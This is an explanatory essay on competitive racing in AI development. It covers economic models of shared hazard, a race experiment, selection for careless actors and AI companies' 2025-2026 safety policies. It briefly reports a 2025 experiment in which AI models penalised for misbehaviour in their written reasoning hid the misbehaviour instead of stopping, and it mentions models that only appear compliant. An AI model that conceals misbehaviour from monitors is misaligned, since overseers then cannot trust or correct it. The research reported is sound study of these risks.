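A hazard is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard is private if the disaster would harm only the actor that takes the risk, and shared if it would harm everyone. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models three AI companies with a shared hazard. A catastrophe at any one of them, such as a loss of control over AI, wipes out the value of all three.

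Each company divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. It chooses x, the share for capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 between those points, at the rate

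dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

where K is the company's computing power, which doubles every six months, and φ(F) is the productivity of research with AI of capability F. Because of the square root, four times as much computing power for research only doubles its speed. Productivity rises tenfold over the race, since better AI helps with the research.

With a research share of 50%, the race takes 18 months, and half of the progress happens in the last three. Cutting the share to 25% delays the finish by only about four months, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime.

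The hazard at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the danger of having AI of a given capability in use, which lasts as long as the AI does. The term with k(F) is the danger of training something stronger whose properties nobody knows yet, so it grows with speed. Safety knowledge reduces both. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by 64%.

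A slower company reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed to the risks at that level. Gan chose numbers for which the extra knowledge reduces risk more than the extra time adds to it. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, waiting would only prolong the danger, and even companies acting together would have no reason to slow down. Anyone who doubts that an extra year would produce useful safety research has reason to doubt the rest of the model too.

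The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the hazard over the whole race, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12, or a chance of about 11%. Gan defines the "value of a month" as the reduction in H from one more month of delay. At the racing pace, this value is 0.083, or 8.3%, so a month's delay by all three companies would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

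Waiting a month makes a company's profits worth 0.25% less to it and can let a rival get ahead in the competition for commercial leadership, which makes up half of the industry's total value. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08, so a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5. A company with a year's lead over two evenly matched rivals would win commercial leadership 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time in an even race.

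Suppose one of three companies considers waiting a month while the other two carry on. Its delay would reduce the danger equally for all three, but it counts only its own third of the benefit. It would lose 0.25% from delayed profits and 2.5% from worse odds of winning the prize, so it waits only if its own benefit is at least 2.75% and the total is at least 8.25%. If a common rule slowed all three equally, nobody would fall behind and each would lose only the 0.25%. The companies would therefore accept the rule even if each one's delay brought only about one thirty-third as much total benefit.

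Gan works out what happens with and without each of the two causes of racing, the contest for the prize and the disregard for harm to rivals:

| Situation | Smallest value of a month that justifies waiting | Research share | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race for the prize and ignore harm to rivals | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Companies race for the prize but count harm to rivals | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
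| Speed does not affect the prize, and companies ignore harm to rivals | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all companies | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest accounts for 91% or 39% of the difference between a 75% and a 6% chance of catastrophe, depending on whether Gan removes it first or second. Removing it first lowers the chance from 75% to 12%. If companies already counted the harm to their rivals, the chance would be 33%, and removing the contest would then lower it to 6%. The two shares average 65%.

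The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A company that counts only a third of the harm acts as though the prize were worth three times as much. Neither cause alone would lead companies to use more than about 3% of their computing power for research.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing companies would put half of their computing power into research. Gan then set the strength of competition to the level that would make them choose half. The calculation shows what would have to be true for companies to race that fast, and how much they would slow down if the causes went away. It gives no independent evidence that AI companies are in such a race.

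If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were lower, at 25%, a common rule would reduce it to 3.8%. The contest would explain 69% of the difference if removed first and 20% if removed second, or 44% on average, so ignoring harm to rivals would become the larger cause.

Surveys of AI researchers cited by Gan give median estimates of the chance of catastrophe between 5% and 10%, although the questions were not specifically about a full-speed race. If the chance is below about 12%, the contest is not needed to explain the assumed pace, because impatience for profits and disregard for rivals would be enough to make companies put more than half of their computing power into research.

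The length of the race matters less, as long as it is not very short. If the race took 36 months at full speed, a common rule would stretch it to 84 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If it took less than about 13 months, companies would not settle on a research share of 50%, however strong or weak the contest. At the contest's baseline strength, they would race at the highest share available.

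The common rule in the table is also hard to imagine in practice. Companies would use only 0.06% of their computing power for capability research for almost six years, while their computing power grew nearly 3,000-fold. Investors would have little reason to pay for all those chips if AI hardly improved. Gan also considers a rule that could delay the finish by at most 12 months. Under that rule, the race would take 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%, a much smaller improvement.

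In Gan's model, companies forced to do more safety research respond by racing harder, which offsets some of the benefit. If each had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, it would put the other 75% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would bring that chance down to 4.1%. But the model leaves revenue from customers out of companies' payoffs, so they are willing to give up all of their customers for the race. Real companies need that revenue to pay for chips, so they could not respond so strongly.

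Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, it could lower the risk but would not slow the race.

### Whether more rivals make the race more dangerous

In Gan's baseline, two racing companies put 11% of their computing power into research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. With three companies, the figures are 50% and 75%. Four or five companies would use all the computing power left after safety research, and the chance of catastrophe would reach 81%. Each extra company adds a rival who could win and reduces the share of the harm that any one company takes into account.

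This calculation assumes that each company's contribution to the danger shrinks as others join. If every company instead added a fixed amount of danger, each might race less hard as more joined, but the total risk would still rise with every company added, up to the five that Gan considers.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed improve a firm's chance of building AGI first, while resources put into safety lower the chance of catastrophe but delay AGI. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

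Polborn, one of the three authors, had earlier found the opposite effect in a different model. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes some unknown threshold. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium, and all players then choose the same level. Two competitors are enough to create the danger, but adding more makes the players less reckless.

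In all the models, a rival makes developers less careful, but their results differ on whether a race between five companies is worse than a race between two. That matters for proposals to merge AI companies, because mergers would also leave fewer people in control of a very powerful technology. Merging all the companies into one would end the race but create the kind of monopoly a single company would need to outgrow the rest of the world.

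### Open research and restraint by one company

Publishing research could remove both causes that Gan identifies. If every company immediately released all its findings on capability, none could get ahead, so none would gain from hurrying. Each company's research would also make everyone's AI more capable, so the company would face all the danger its research added. Gan shows that companies would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule.

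Real publication is slower and less complete than this. A company that publishes six months late keeps a six-month lead, and one that holds back its best ideas again has a private reason to speed up. Foreign rivals could also read what domestic companies published, which the model leaves out. In a separate analysis of openness in AI development, Bostrom warns that sharing source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could tighten competition. That is plausible if openness lets followers catch up only part of the way, because a leader whose rivals are close behind has less room for caution.

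When Armstrong and colleagues warn about too much information, they mean another kind of openness. In their model, teams learn how capable their rivals are but cannot use what those rivals have built. A company that published its test scores but kept its methods secret would create the same situation, and it might make rivals more anxious without making the race more equal.

One company slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of Gan's three companies cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from applying the same limit to all three. If the company cuts its share to 10% instead, its rivals cut theirs to 46% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 68%.

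If one company slows down, its rivals might not. Their response depends on how large the prize is compared with what each company would earn without it. When the prize is large, a company whose rival drops back has more to lose in a catastrophe and becomes more careful. But a modest slowdown by one company makes the others go faster when the prize is small. The model's baseline is exactly on the boundary between these two cases, so the model is a weak guide to how real rivals would react.

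Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, they find that a firm that convincingly commits to slower and safer development should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, though, a company that had promised to keep to the common pace would always gain by breaking its promise, so the promise would need enforcement to be believable. Monitoring and penalties can remove that gain, provided rivals detect cheating in time.

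### Racing for something that is expected to do harm

Firms may race to build AGI even if they expect it to do them more harm than good. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this happens once the number of firms passes a threshold. With fewer firms, each can expect to gain from building AGI.

Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, which would cost each firm 100. If the catastrophe does not happen, the firm that built the AGI earns 60. A firm with no rival can expect to lose 20 by building it (0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 = −20), so it is better off not building. But if a rival is going to build it regardless, a firm that stays out can expect to lose 50. If it joins the race and has an even chance of winning, it faces the same danger but also has a 25% chance of earning 60, so it can expect to lose only 35. Both firms therefore race, although both would be better off if neither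 did.

The harm from a catastrophe doesn't affect the firm's decision because the firm expects to suffer it either way. Tan's *The Suicide Region* makes the same point about countries. Standard investment theory predicts that people will wait before making a highly uncertain investment, but the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in a global catastrophe. Tan models them as rivals who deploy early to avoid being second. Each compares going first with letting the other go first, and because both would suffer the harm in either case, it doesn't affect their choice.

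The argument is weaker if joining the race makes a catastrophe more likely. In the example, a firm should stay out if its entry would raise the chance of catastrophe from 50% to more than about 62%. A small company joining a crowded race might reasonably think its entry barely affects the risk, but that reasoning doesn't hold for a leading company that sets the pace for everyone else, or for one of only two countries in a race.

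The model may also explain why the heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while they spend billions on development. According to UChicago Harris, a firm might want industry-wide rules because they would ease the pressure on it to give up safety. Such a firm may be sincerely concerned, but a company could also support rules because they would burden its rivals more than itself. Public statements alone are not enough to tell which motive a company has.

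Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always makes AGI arrive sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on danger reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms that expect to gain from it have a reason to use some of the resources to protect that gain. Limiting computing power could then increase the danger. Once the number of firms passes the critical point, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A government that did not know whether the number of firms was above or below that point could do harm by tightening limits or by relaxing them.

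### How people behave in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when a rival can overtake them. Their main analysis covers 338 people recruited online, who each played a technology company competing against one other person. In every round, both players chose between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5 steps and earned slightly more points. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

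In the experiment, the risk from unsafe moves fell only on the player who made them. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who made unsafe moves half the time under the 60% cap had a 30% chance of losing everything.

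Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. They also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, would predict how often they made unsafe moves. The data supported neither prediction. About 56% of moves were unsafe under each of the two caps. Under the 10% cap, which the researchers added later, 64% were unsafe, so people did take somewhat more risks when the danger was small.

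The rules give players a strong reason to take at least one risk. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize. Even under the 90% cap, a player who makes one unsafe move can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout and tying. But if both players always make unsafe moves under that cap, each can expect only about 7 points. Under the 10% cap, two players who always make unsafe moves can expect 61 points each, slightly more than the 59 they would get by always playing safe.

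After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players responded to their opponent's last move. In the most detailed analysis, among players whose own last move had been safe, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. That would raise an even chance of an unsafe move to about 65%.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both players played safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to make an unsafe move. But this result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move. In the type of analysis the researchers planned in advance, the effects of the opponent's last move and of race position both narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. People who make many unsafe moves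 also influence how their opponents play, so these patterns do not prove that one move caused the next.

Winners of the game made more unsafe moves on average than losers. This follows almost automatically from the rules, because both players have the same number of rounds and only unsafe moves can put one of them ahead. The result is therefore little evidence about whether reckless developers would win a real race, where skill, money and the consequences of accidents also matter. Whether such winners would keep their power depends partly on how often their risks destroyed their gains.

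Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. When this tendency was strong, the most successful strategy under the 10% cap was to make only unsafe moves. Under the 60% cap, it was to start with an unsafe move and then copy the opponent's last move. Under the 90% cap, it was to start with a safe move and then copy the opponent's last move. Two players using this last strategy never make an unsafe move, although each would copy one on the next move if the other made it.

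Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people take more risks in a race than they would alone. One player's recklessness also could not hurt the other, as it can in the models with a shared hazard. A direct test would compare people who race with people who work towards the same prize alone. It would also include some races in which a setback for either player wipes out the earnings of both.

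## When faster growth rewards the least careful actors

Even if nobody lowered their standards, careless actors could gain power by growing faster than careful ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this selection effect could favour countries or companies that take shortcuts on safety, as well as those that ignore ethical limits, such as environmental rules or legal protections for digital minds (AI systems that might be conscious).

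*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) introduces its experiment with competing AI agents by noting that selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. For selection to favor less careful countries or companies, some must be less careful than others, stay that way as they grow, and grow faster because of it.

### How a small difference in growth adds up

In a hypothetical example, two countries have fully automated economies that could each double their output every 10 months. The careful country tests each new generation of machines for two months before it builds more, so its output doubles every 12 months. The careless country skips the tests. At the start, the careful country produces 60% of their combined output.

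| Months | Careful country's output | Careless country's output | Careless country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| 12 | 120 | 92 | 43% |
| 24 | 240 | 211 | 47% |
| 35 | 453 | 453 | 50% |
| 60 | 1,920 | 2,560 | 57% |
| 120 | 61,440 | 163,840 | 73% |

The two countries' outputs are equal when 60 × 2^(t/12) = 40 × 2^(t/10), which gives t = 60 × log₂(1.5), or about 35 months. By then, the careless country's output has doubled 3.5 times.

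At an ordinary pace, the same proportional gap would mean the careless country grew by 3% a year and the careful one by about 2.5%. The careless country would then take about 82 years to catch up, compared with less than three under explosive growth. Over those 82 years, voters could change governments many times, and other countries could negotiate treaties or develop safer versions of the technology.

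Explosive growth also puts a country at a much greater disadvantage for taking precautions that need a fixed amount of time, such as waiting for the results of a trial. At 3% growth a year, adding a two-month test to each 23-year doubling would slow the careful country by less than 1%, and the careless country would need almost 2,000 years to catch up.

How far the shares move depends on how long growth lasts. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity could use 100 times as much energy by capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts. If the two countries' combined output grew a hundredfold and then stopped growing, the careless country would end up with about 61% of it, a clear lead, but the careful country would still be a serious rival.

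A larger economy could protect a careful country's lead. If an economy's growth rate were proportional to its output, as in the hyperbolic model described earlier, the careful country, with 60% of output, would grow 50% faster than the careless one, with 40%, because of size alone. Skipping tests makes the careless country only 20% faster, so it would fall further behind. But if the careless country started with the larger economy, its size would add to its advantage.

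### Ethical limits

An ethical limit slows growth when it reduces what an actor can build or reinvest. For example, suppose a firm reinvests 60% of its output, but then its digital workers win the right to wages, which they spend on themselves, and reinvestment falls to 50%. A rival that pays its digital workers nothing and still reinvests 60% will grow 20% faster, the same gap as in the example of the two countries. MacAskill and Moorhouse list wages and property among the rights that society might grant to digital minds. They also warn that owners would gain from designing AI systems to be as productive as possible, much as farmers have bred chickens to grow as fast as possible, regardless of the effect on the chickens.

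A company that skips safety tests might destroy itself in an accident, but one that mistreats conscious AI systems may run no risk unless somebody punishes it. Even a small boost to growth from the mistreatment would then increase its share.

Environmental damage is harder to classify, because some of it harms the polluter. Clean air also helps today's economies by keeping workers healthy, although a fully automated economy would lose most of that benefit. Damage on a very large scale would harm everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if fusion power grew to half the power of the sunlight reaching Earth, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by tens of degrees.

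An actor that holds back can also permanently lose access to resources. If one country builds solar farms across the high seas while another waits for a treaty, there may be little left to share by the time they agree on one. The country that waited would have less room to grow, even if it later stopped holding back.

### When accidents cancel out the advantage

Carelessness also has costs. Suppose it adds d to an actor's growth rate and h to its private hazard (here, its yearly chance of ruin). If careful actors grow at the rate g, a careless actor that starts with output Y₀ has an expected output after t years of

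Y₀ × e^((g + d − h)t)

A careless actor grows faster by d, but its chance of surviving falls at the rate h. If many careless actors face separate accidents, their combined share rises when d is greater than h and falls when d is smaller.

In the example of the two countries, skipping tests adds about 14 percentage points a year to the growth rate, with continuous compounding. If 100 careless firms had that advantage and a private hazard of 5% a year, accidents would ruin 39 of them within ten years. Each of the other 61 would be four times as large as a careful firm that started at the same size, so together they would produce 2.4 times as much as 100 careful firms.

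With a private hazard of 20% a year, only about 14 careless firms survive the ten years, and together they produce about half as much as the 100 careful firms. Careless firms therefore did worse on average. But each survivor is four times as large as any careful firm, so the most powerful firms are all careless ones that got lucky. Predicting who ends up with the most power therefore requires looking at those few survivors as well as the average.

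A single actor that already has a large share s needs a bigger advantage from carelessness, because it has less left to win and more to lose. Its expected share rises at first only if d × (1 − s) is greater than h. The careless country with 40% of output could accept about an 8% chance of ruin each year before its expected share began to fall. A very small country with the same growth advantage could accept about 14%.

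A shared hazard does not affect this comparison. Suppose skipping tests creates no private hazard but gives everyone a 5% hazard each year of a disaster that destroys both countries. Over ten years, the chance of that disaster is 39%, and if it happens, neither country has anything left. If it does not happen, the careless country has 73% of output, the same share it would have had without the danger.

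The same reasoning applies to smaller disasters. If an accident destroys 30% of both the careful and the careless country's economies, their shares stay the same, and if it hurts the careful country more, the careless country's share grows. Selection therefore removes careless actors only when they suffer more than their rivals. It does not reduce the worst risks, such as an engineered pandemic or AI that escapes human control, because those would hurt everyone.

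In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) find a similar pattern for benefits. In their mathematical model, AI systems compete to make more copies of themselves, and "aligned" systems use some of their resources to help humans. If this help makes humanity better off in general, rival systems benefit too, so the aligned systems gain no advantage. They gain one only if humans treat them better than their rivals, for example by restoring them first after a failure that hits every copy of a model at once.

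This works only if humans are good enough at telling helpful systems from the rest and AI systems are not too good at recovering by themselves. The model describes AI systems, but the same logic applies to companies and states. A careful company would gain a competitive advantage from customers, loans or government contracts that careless companies cannot get, but not from making the whole world safer.

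### How much care costs

Competition favors the less careful country much less if care adds little time to each doubling. The table shows the same two countries with different amounts of added time.

| Time care adds to each doubling | Time to draw level if the careless country doubles every 10 months | Time to draw level if it grows at 3% a year | Growth of its output by then |
|---|---|---|---|
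| 50% | 18 months | 41 years | 3-fold |
| 20% | 35 months | 82 years | 11-fold |
| 10% | 5 years | 151 years | 86-fold |
| 5% | 10 years | 288 years | 5,000-fold |

If total output could grow only a hundredfold, the careless country would catch up only if care lengthened each doubling by at least 9%. A careful leader with a modest safety budget might therefore lose some of its share but keep the lead.

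AI could make care much cheaper by doing safety research, checking designs and monitoring machines, but a trial that has to run for two months in the real world would still take two months. How much slower the careful country is depends on whether testing speeds up as much as building does. If AI halved the time for both, the careful country would still be 20% slower.

Some precautions might speed up growth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the benefits of reliable systems as one reason competition need not reduce safety. A factory that tests its robots may lose less time to breakdowns, and it would have the same reason to test them without rivals. The selection argument applies only to precautions that cost an actor more than they save.

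A leader could also use its lead to work on safety. The careful country is nearly six months ahead, the time the careless country needs to grow from 40 to 60. The leader could run about three two-month tests before the careless country caught up. It would do better to save that time for the most dangerous steps than to use it on routine tests. A six-month lead might be enough if the danger lasted for only a few generations of machines, but if every generation brought new dangers, the leader would eventually have to lower its safety standards or give up its lead.

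### Whether customers and insurers punish carelessness

Customers can punish carelessness by avoiding companies with bad safety records. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that people will prefer honest and reliable AI models, and expect competition in an open market to favour them. But that outcome depends on what customers reward. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, AI agents answered arithmetic problems in two artificial markets, one favouring accuracy and the other favouring low use of tokens (the chunks of text that a language model processes). Agents with different traits came to dominate each market.

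Customers also care most about harm to themselves. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that markets give companies much less reason to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders than to prevent small accidents or accidents involving their products. Lawsuits are supposed to correct this by making companies pay for that harm, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. For example, if a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion, or 1% of that.

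Trout proposes making a few leading AI developers buy insurance against catastrophes, ideally from a single specialised insurer that they own together. The insurer would want to reduce the risk, and could do so by inspecting developers, charging careless ones more and funding safety research. Each developer would then pay for part of the risk it creates for everyone. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has a commercial interest in the idea, but the article also reports the case against it. Insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking. No insurer could pay for a disaster that destroyed the economy, so premiums would never reflect the worst risks.

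Regulators might do better if they can tell who is careless. In Lo and Zhao's model, strong penalties combined with imperfect checks can favour AI systems that only appear to comply. They cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

### Lenient vehicle testers in New York

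Customers sometimes prefer a business that breaks the rules. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle-emissions tests at 11,423 licensed facilities in New York State between 2007 and 2010. Most of these facilities also repair cars, so keeping a customer is worth far more than the fee for a test. The state fixes that fee, so facilities cannot compete on price, but they can compete by illegally passing cars that should fail. This benefits the driver but harms everyone who breathes the air.

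Strict testing lost facilities customers, because drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same facility the next year. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a facility's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or about 0.09 points after the researchers accounted for neighbourhood, mileage, and the make, model and age of the car. This effect is small, but 93% of cars passed, so there were few failures to turn into passes. The researchers estimated that one more rival led facilities to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

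Facilities in busy areas might have passed more cars for innocent reasons, so Bennett and colleagues compared them with 442 facilities that test only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars. These have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. The study also compared older and newer cars, which faced different rules. Mechanics can hide a fault by clearing a car's computer, which leaves some of its self-checks incomplete. Cars built in 2000 or earlier could pass with two incomplete checks, but newer cars with only one. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Making cheating harder seems to have removed most of the problem without reducing the number of rivals.

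Facilities that cheated faced little risk. In 2010, the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 testing licences and suspended 109. A facility's chance of losing its licence that year was about 0.6%, and presumably lower if it was honest.

New facilities responded at least three times as strongly to nearby rivals as established ones did. Bennett and colleagues connect this with a theory that companies break rules to enter a market and obey them once established. If that is common, selection is weaker than the example of the two countries suggests, because careless actors become more careful as they grow and have more to lose. In New York, 40% of new facilities stopped testing within a year and another 34% in the year after, so leniency did not reliably lead to success.

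The study compares places where facilities had more or fewer rivals, and it does not track whether lenient facilities took over the market. It is good evidence that strict facilities lose customers and that competition makes rule-breaking more common, but weaker evidence that rule-breakers come to dominate. Facilities with a fixed price also had fewer honest ways to compete than AI companies, which can offer lower prices or better models.

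Carmakers show a similar pattern in a market where prices vary. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study based on cars' actual emissions, because Volkswagen's software could recognise a laboratory test and change how the car behaved. The researchers measured competition by a carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models available to buyers. They found that fiercer competition was associated with more cheating.

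### Experiments on competition and morality

Controlled experiments find a much less consistent effect. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked 45 research teams to each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran all 45 themselves, with 18,123 randomly assigned participants, about 400 per design. Because the designs and analysis plans were fixed in advance and every result counted, no team could omit a disappointing result.

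About half of the designs measured cheating, and most of the others measured generosity. In one cheating design, people earned £0.10 for each puzzle they said they had solved. In the competitive version, they also won £0.70 if they reported more than another participant, and the researchers measured how much they exaggerated. In one generosity design, people competed for a £10 bonus and then decided how much of a separate £0.50 to give to charity.

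On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.085 standard deviations (95% interval 0.022 to 0.147). Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. A randomly chosen person from the competitive version would have behaved worse than one from the ordinary version about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. In the half of the designs that the teams rated most highly, the evidence was too weak to suggest any effect.

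Results also differed between designs by more than chance could explain. The true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. Huber and colleagues could not explain this variation. They found no clear difference between designs in which bad behaviour helped people win and those in which it did not, although they had little statistical power to detect one.

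These experiments were short online games between strangers for small sums, so they provide little evidence about states competing for power. They also tested whether competition changes how people behave, which is the mechanism behind a race to the bottom. A selection effect could be strong even if competition changed no one's morals, as long as unscrupulous people won more often and used their winnings to compete again. Testing that would require a game with many rounds in which earlier winners had more resources. The evidence from ordinary markets and experiments suggests that competition can encourage misconduct, but that the effect depends heavily on what wins customers and how easy it is to cheat.

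### Whether rising incomes make societies more careful

Growth itself might make people more cautious. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that as incomes rise, societies seem to spend more on safety, fight fewer wars and become more likely to adopt democratic institutions. They also argue on theoretical grounds that richer people should be more cautious, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

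A simple formula shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the value of a person's life is 1 − 1/c, where c is their consumption and life is barely worth living at c = 1. Someone at c = 4 would accept up to a 14% chance of death to double their consumption, while someone ten times richer would accept only 1.3%. On this view, the leaders of a very rich country would have little reason to risk disaster for a larger share of world output.

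The argument that wealth makes people more cautious is more convincing for people who want to consume than for people who want power. Doubling a billionaire's income hardly changes how the billionaire lives, but a ruler who wants to beat a rival or spread an ideology may care just as much about the next 10% of world output as about the previous 10%. Ordinary citizens might become more cautious but have no influence over such a ruler. For MacAskill and Moorhouse, caution also depends on capturing more of the wealth from AI before AI poses catastrophic risks, and an intelligence explosion could bring the risks first.

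Rising incomes could even strengthen selection for the least careful actors. If citizens of a democracy demanded longer safety tests as they grew richer, while a dictatorship kept reinvesting as much as it could, the gap between their growth rates would widen. So wealth would reduce the danger most reliably if it made every major actor more careful at about the same time.

### Whether others would unite against a reckless actor

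Careful countries could refuse to trade with a reckless one, or deny it chips and machine tools. If six careful countries each produced 10% of world output and a reckless country produced the other 40%, the six would together have more than enough economic weight to slow it down. But each would lose trade by imposing sanctions, while all six would benefit if the sanctions worked, so each would prefer to leave the job to the others. Lo and Zhao find the same weakness in their model, where checking which AI systems deserve help takes effort. If everybody shares the benefits equally, people who don't check do better than those who do.

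An alliance that solved this problem could have an advantage over less cooperative rivals. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* describes a widely held theory that competition between groups led humans to evolve a willingness to make sacrifices for their own group, although researchers have tested this theory less than other explanations. Competition may therefore favour cooperation within an alliance even when it favours aggression towards outsiders, much as soldiers in an army cooperate closely to defeat an enemy.

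## What AI companies have done under competition in 2025 and 2026

The leading AI companies compete fiercely for customers and investors while warning that their own technology could be disastrous. In October 2026, Anthropic told potential investors that its AI could pose existential risks to humanity, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. These companies' conduct in 2025 and 2026 is the closest there is to a real test of whether competition makes developers less careful and whether the less careful ones gain ground.

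### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it may adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) revises the company's policy on models that could cause severe harm. Under that policy, a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement must have adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability must also have them during development.

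OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a careless release creates a 2% yearly chance of a disaster, and a similar release by a second company would raise that to 2.2%. The second company could reasonably call the increase small. But if five companies each add 0.2 percentage points on the same reasoning, the chance rises to 3%.

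The clause resembles the strategy of starting safe and then copying the opponent, which did well in Fernández Domingos and Han's simulated race. If every developer had such a clause, one careless launch could free all the other developers from their usual standards and start a race to the bottom.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. The Decoder also cited recent reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Those reports are more direct evidence of declining care than the clause, which only permits a change that might never come. However, OpenAI was also building up a set of faster automated tests, so shorter reviews were not necessarily less thorough.

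Anthropic narrowed its safety commitments in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The original policy, from September 2023, included a pledge to pause development and release if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace, and careful ones could no longer do useful safety research.

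The new commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. They also depend on Anthropic's rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| No rival is close to building such a model | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
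| Every rival that is close has strong safety measures | To delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good |
| Some rival that is close lacks strong safety measures | No promise to delay |

Anthropic does not list the last situation, but neither of its promises to delay covers it. In the models of racing, this is also the situation where developers take the most risk.

The old pledge always had an escape clause, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From 2024, it could do so if a rival was about to reach one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it might lower if rivals were careless, but it now starts from a lower one and promises to raise it if rivals are careful or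 far behind.

Anthropic gave competition as one of its reasons for the change. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also cited the lack of effective regulation. Another reason had little to do with rivals. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had crossed a danger threshold would have forced Anthropic to pause or adopt very costly safeguards, so it had an incentive not to announce it.

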